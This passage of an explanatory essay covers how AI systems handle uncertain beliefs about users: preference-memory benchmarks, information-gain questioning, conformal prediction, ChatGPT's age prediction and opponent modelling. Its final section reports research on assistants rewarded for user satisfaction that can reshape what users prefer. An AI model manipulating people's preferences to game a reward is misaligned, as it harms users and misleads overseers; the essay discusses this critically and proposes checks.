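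They then tested eight language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, on conversations with 250 invented users. When the models wrote their own replies, 83% of replies used an acceptable strategy for established preferences, 37% for uncertain ones and 48% for revised ones. In most failures, the model acted on the remembered preference. This was the main strategy in 59% of replies when the preference was uncertain and 52% when it had been revised.

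The models did much better at choosing among four ready-made replies, two of them acceptable. They picked an acceptable one 82% of the time under uncertainty. Random guessing would succeed half the time, so comparing this with 37% somewhat exaggerates the gap. If a model guesses whenever it can't tell which replies are acceptable, a score of 82% means it can tell in about 65% of cases, which is still far above 37%.

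When Dey and colleagues told the models which strategy to use, the models followed it on 95% of turns. So they could write a suitable question, but usually didn't without being told. MirageBench found something similar with over-inference. The models it tested could identify what the facts supported, but still invented details when they personalised an answer.

Better prompts hardly helped. Giving the models worked examples raised the share of acceptable strategies by 3.5 percentage points when preferences were uncertain and by 4.7 when they had been revised, but lowered it by 3.4 when they were established. The examples seem to have made the models more cautious in general. Even telling the models whether each preference was established, uncertain or revised raised the score by less than one point in the two cases where they did badly.

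Training worked better. In four smaller open models, a simple probe of the model's internal activity could identify which case applied 80.5% of the time, but this information had little connection with the strategy the model used. The researchers first trained these models with reinforcement learning that rewarded good replies, which raised the overall share of acceptable strategies from 48% to 55.5%. They then added a reward for bringing the model's internal representation of its strategy closer to the preferences people had expressed in that case. This raised the share to 65.5% with invented users who had not appeared in training.

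The main scores come from simulated conversations judged by language models, although people checked a sample. An acceptable strategy doesn't guarantee a good reply. For example, an irrelevant question may annoy a user more than a reasonable guess. Under uncertainty, GPT-5.4 used acceptable strategies most often, in 62% of replies, but simulated users accepted only 52% of its replies. They accepted 66% of Opus 4.7's replies, although only 45% used acceptable strategies.

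### Choosing a question worth asking

A question is useful if the answer is hard to predict and depends on the thing the observer wants to know. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, measure this with expected information gain. If θ is the thing to learn, y the answer and x the question, the gain is:

$$EIG(x) = H[p(y;x)] - E_{\theta}\bigl[H[p(y \mid \theta;x)]\bigr]$$

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit for a fair coin flip and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term measures how unpredictable the answer is now, and the second measures how unpredictable it would still be, on average, if the observer already knew θ.

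Suppose the office assistant gives a 50% probability that a curt user is busy, 30% that she always writes like this and 20% that she is angry. It could ask "Are you short of time today?" She would say yes 95% of the time if she is busy and 20% of the time otherwise. It could also ask "Is everything all right?" She would say yes 80% of the time if she is angry and 90% of the time otherwise.

| Question | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty left if the cause were known | Expected gain |
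|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you short of time today?" | 0.98 bits | 0.50 bits | 0.48 bits |
| "Is everything all right?" | 0.53 bits | 0.52 bits | 0.01 bits |

If the user says yes to the first question, the probability that she is busy rises from 50% to 83%. The second question is nearly useless, because most people say yes out of politeness, whatever their mood.

BED-LLM applies this idea with a language model in the following steps:

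1. The model proposes many possible answers to the thing it wants to learn.
2. It checks each possibility against everything the person has said and removes those that don't fit.
3. It gives the remaining possibilities equal probability.
4. It proposes several questions and estimates the expected gain of each.
5. It asks the best one, records the reply and starts again.

Choudhury and colleagues added the second and third steps because the models' own beliefs were unreliable. The models put far too much probability on a few possibilities, and even GPT-4o often proposed ones that contradicted earlier replies. In the game of 20 Questions, where a player identifies something by asking questions, their method raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over prompting the model directly. It also improved film recommendations for simulated users whose answers came from a different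 model.

Overconfidence affects this method too, because the information an observer expects from a question can't exceed the uncertainty it thinks it has. The writing assistant that was 98% sure of a false hypothesis after 20 suggestions had only 0.14 bits of uncertainty left between its two hypotheses, so it would expect at most 0.14 bits of information from any question. Spreading belief over many possibilities, as BED-LLM does, reduces this danger but can discard knowledge about which of them are more likely.

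Information gain also doesn't measure how useful the answer will be to the observer. For the next ten minutes, the office assistant should keep its replies short whether the user is busy or always writes curtly. Asking which is true helps little until the assistant has to decide what to store in its memory. To choose well, an observer has to estimate how much the answer would improve its decision, as in the off-switch game, and weigh that against the drawbacks of asking.

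### Asking when several options remain

Another approach is to set a target success rate and have the system ask for help only as often as it needs to meet that target. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) does this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that produces a set of options instead of a single guess. In the paper's example, a person tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter.

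The robot's language model lists four possible actions, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model gives each of the five a probability. Before using the robot, the researchers collect scenarios where they know the right option and use them to decide how small a probability the robot can safely ignore.

Suppose they have 99 such scenarios and want a success rate of at least 90%. They score each scenario as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right option, so a high score means the model did badly. They sort the scores from low to high and take the 90th, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that score is 0.85, the robot must keep every option the model gives a probability of at least 1 − 0.85, or 15%.

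If the robot gives 60% to the plastic bowl and 30% to the metal one, it keeps both and asks which she means. If it gives 88% to the plastic bowl and 8% to the metal one, it keeps only the plastic bowl and goes ahead. For a new scenario from the same source, the set C satisfies:

$$P(\text{right option} \in C) \geq 1-\epsilon$$

Here ε is the permitted failure rate, 10% in the example. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, because the threshold comes from how the model performed. Poor probabilities lead to larger sets, so the robot asks more often. Ren and colleagues report that their method needed 10% to 24% less help than the alternatives they tested.

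The formula gives an average over possible sets of 99 scenarios and over new cases, so an unlucky set could give a lower rate. For their system, the researchers used 400 scenarios and a stricter threshold so that the guarantee would hold for 99% of such sets. For tasks with several steps, they score each sequence by its worst step, because one wrong action can make the task fail.

The guarantee assumes that new scenarios come from the same distribution as the test scenarios, and that the person answers correctly when the robot asks. The first assumption fails if an office gets a new group of users, or if a user changes. The second is a strong assumption, given that participants in the puzzle study often accepted wrong placements.

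A 90% success rate is also an average over all scenarios. If the robot acts without help in half of them and all its failures occur there, 20% of its unassisted actions are wrong. The rate can also differ between groups, as accuracy did for day and night workers in the earlier example. To protect night workers, the smaller group, the company would need enough test scenarios from them to set a separate threshold.

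Beliefs about people add another difficulty, because someone has to mark the right option in every test scenario. The person can say which of the two bowls she meant, but to label the cause of a curt message, the researchers would have to rely on the sender's own account or another substitute, and the guarantee would then cover that substitute rather than the actual cause.

### When one mistake is worse than another

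When asking every user is too intrusive and one possible mistake would do much more harm than the other, a system can act as if the more dangerous possibility were true, even if it is less likely. ChatGPT's age prediction, which estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18, is an example.

ChatGPT uses several signals to decide whether an account should have the extra protections of the teen version, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. Lacsina's *ChatGPT will now guess your age to protect teens from sensitive content* describes them as behavioural and account-level signals, including the user's stated age and how long the account has existed. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* also lists usage patterns and occasional analysis of language.

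OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* says that the company defaults to a safer experience when it isn't confident about someone's age or has incomplete information. Adults can prove their age to remove the restrictions.

Let p be the probability that the user is under 18. Let the harm of giving a minor the adult version be m, and the harm of giving an adult the teen version be a. The teen version does less expected harm when:

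$$p > \frac{a}{a+m}$$

Suppose that giving a minor the adult version is nine times as bad as giving an adult the teen version. The system should then give the teen version to anyone with more than a 10% chance of being a minor. Among users with a 12% chance, 88% are adults, but the whole group should still get the teen version. When few users are minors, most of the people the system restricts may well be adults, even if its probabilities are perfectly calibrated.

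The system can apply teen protections to a user who is probably an adult, but it shouldn't record that she is a teenager, because another part of the product could then treat a cautious decision as a confident belief.

A safe default helps only if the system can tell when it is unsure. Suppose that 15% of a group of users are minors, but the system gives each user in the group a 3% probability of being one. That is too low to trigger the default, so the system would give the whole group the adult version.

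OpenAI admits in *building towards age prediction* that even the most advanced systems will sometimes struggle to predict age. TechRadar reports that more than a few adult subscribers ended up in teen mode. Predictions can also change, so the system may move an adult to teen mode after she has used the normal version for some time. She then gets an e-mail and a request in ChatGPT to verify her age.

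This appeal limits the harm to adults, though they give up some time and privacy to use it. It doesn't catch the opposite mistake, since a teenager with the adult version has little reason to report it. If the company counted only successful appeals, it would see many adults it had wrongly restricted and hardly any minors it had missed. It might then raise the threshold when it should lower it. To measure both errors, the company needs a sample of users whose ages it knows from another source.

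### When the other agent is an opponent

In the cases so far, the observed agent has had no reason to mislead the observer. But in a negotiation or a game, the other side may gain by exploiting what the observer believes. *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Michael Johanson and Michael Bowling, 2009) addresses this problem in poker. The program it describes relies on its model of an opponent only as far as its observations support that model.

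Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors seems to play rock 80% of the time and the other two moves 10% each. An observer that trusts this estimate completely should always play paper, which earns an average of 0.7 points a round if a win scores 1 and a loss scores -1. But an opponent who notices can switch to scissors and win every time. The observer could instead play each move at random a third of the time, which guarantees an average of zero but gains nothing from the opponent's habit.

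A data-biased response lies between these. The observer assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability p, and otherwise plays whatever is worst for the observer. It then finds the strategy with the best average result under this assumption:

| Trust in the model (p) | Best strategy | Average result if the model is right | Worst average result if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.42 | Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
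| 0.42 to 0.74 | Paper two-thirds of the time, rock one-third | +0.47 | −0.33 |
| Above 0.74 | Always paper | +0.70 | −1 |

How large p is depends on the number of observations. Suppose the observer sets p to n/(n + 5) after n rounds. After three rounds, p is 0.38, so the observer still protects itself completely. After four, p is 0.44, and the observer starts to take advantage of the opponent's habit. After 15, it plays only paper.

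Poker has so many situations that a player may see an opponent in some of them hundreds of times and in others never. Johanson and Bowling's method sets a separate level of trust, p, for each situation. The program can exploit a habit it has often seen, such as folding too readily at one point in the hand, while assuming the worst where it has little or no data. An earlier version used one p for the whole game, so it could trust a guess as much as a well-supported estimate.

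Counting observations doesn't protect the observer from an opponent who behaves predictably for a while and then changes. A seller's program might concede quickly in ten small deals to make a buyer's program expect the same in a large one. A cap on p limits the damage. In the example, a cap of 0.7 would stop the observer from ever playing only paper and keep its expected loss to at most a third of a point a round. The cap should be lower when the stakes are higher than in the deals the observer has seen.

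This kind of caution suits situations in which the other side gains when the observer loses. It would be a poor way to treat most users, because an assistant that assumed the worst of a new user until it had seen enough of her behaviour would insult many honest people.

### How actions shape the evidence

An observer's decisions also determine what it will see next. In *Why Most People Disapprove of Me* (2005), Jerker Denrell explains how this can produce a bias against people even if everyone judges fairly what they have seen. People tend to avoid someone who made a bad impression and meet again with someone who made a good one. Further meetings can correct an impression that was too favourable, but an unfairly bad one persists because there are no further meetings.

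An assistant can make the same mistake. Suppose the writing assistant stops offering suggestions to anyone who rejects three in a row. Among users who each accept half of its suggestions, it will have stopped for 79% within 20 suggestions. If it records that these users dislike suggestions, nothing they do afterwards can show that the record is wrong, because they get no more suggestions to accept. If it instead overestimates how much a user likes suggestions because they accepted the first three, the error doesn't last, because it keeps making suggestions and the user's responses correct the estimate.

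The assistant's measured accuracy would also be too high, because it never tests its belief about the users it stopped helping and so never counts its mistakes about them. The remedy is to keep collecting some evidence with little disruption, for example by offering one suggestion a month to users who seem not to want any. This accepts a small expected loss now to make better decisions later. The same policy would be reckless if the test could do serious harm, as it could if it meant giving unrestricted access to someone who is probably a child.

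The observer's actions can also change the person. If the office assistant wrongly stores the belief that a user prefers short answers, and always gives her short ones, she may get used to them and come to prefer them. The belief would then be true because the assistant acted on it, and ordinary calibration tests would count this as a success.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll and colleagues point out that systems designed as if people's preferences were fixed may be rewarded for changing them. For example, if a company rewards an assistant for satisfied users, the assistant can score well either by learning what users want or by making them want what it already provides. Training doesn't distinguish between the two unless the designers find a way to make it do so.

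One partial safeguard is to check predictions against choices that the assistant hasn't influenced. The company could let a random group of users choose between short and long answers from the start, and compare them with users whose answer length the assistant chose. A growing difference between the groups would suggest that the assistant is shaping preferences as well as learning them.

The comparison wouldn't settle which preferences the assistant should serve. A user who now likes short answers may be glad of the change, or she may regret it because she thinks she used to read more carefully. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to define a system's goal when preferences can change. Each one either risked encouraging the system to influence people in ways they wouldn't want or made it too cautious to be useful.
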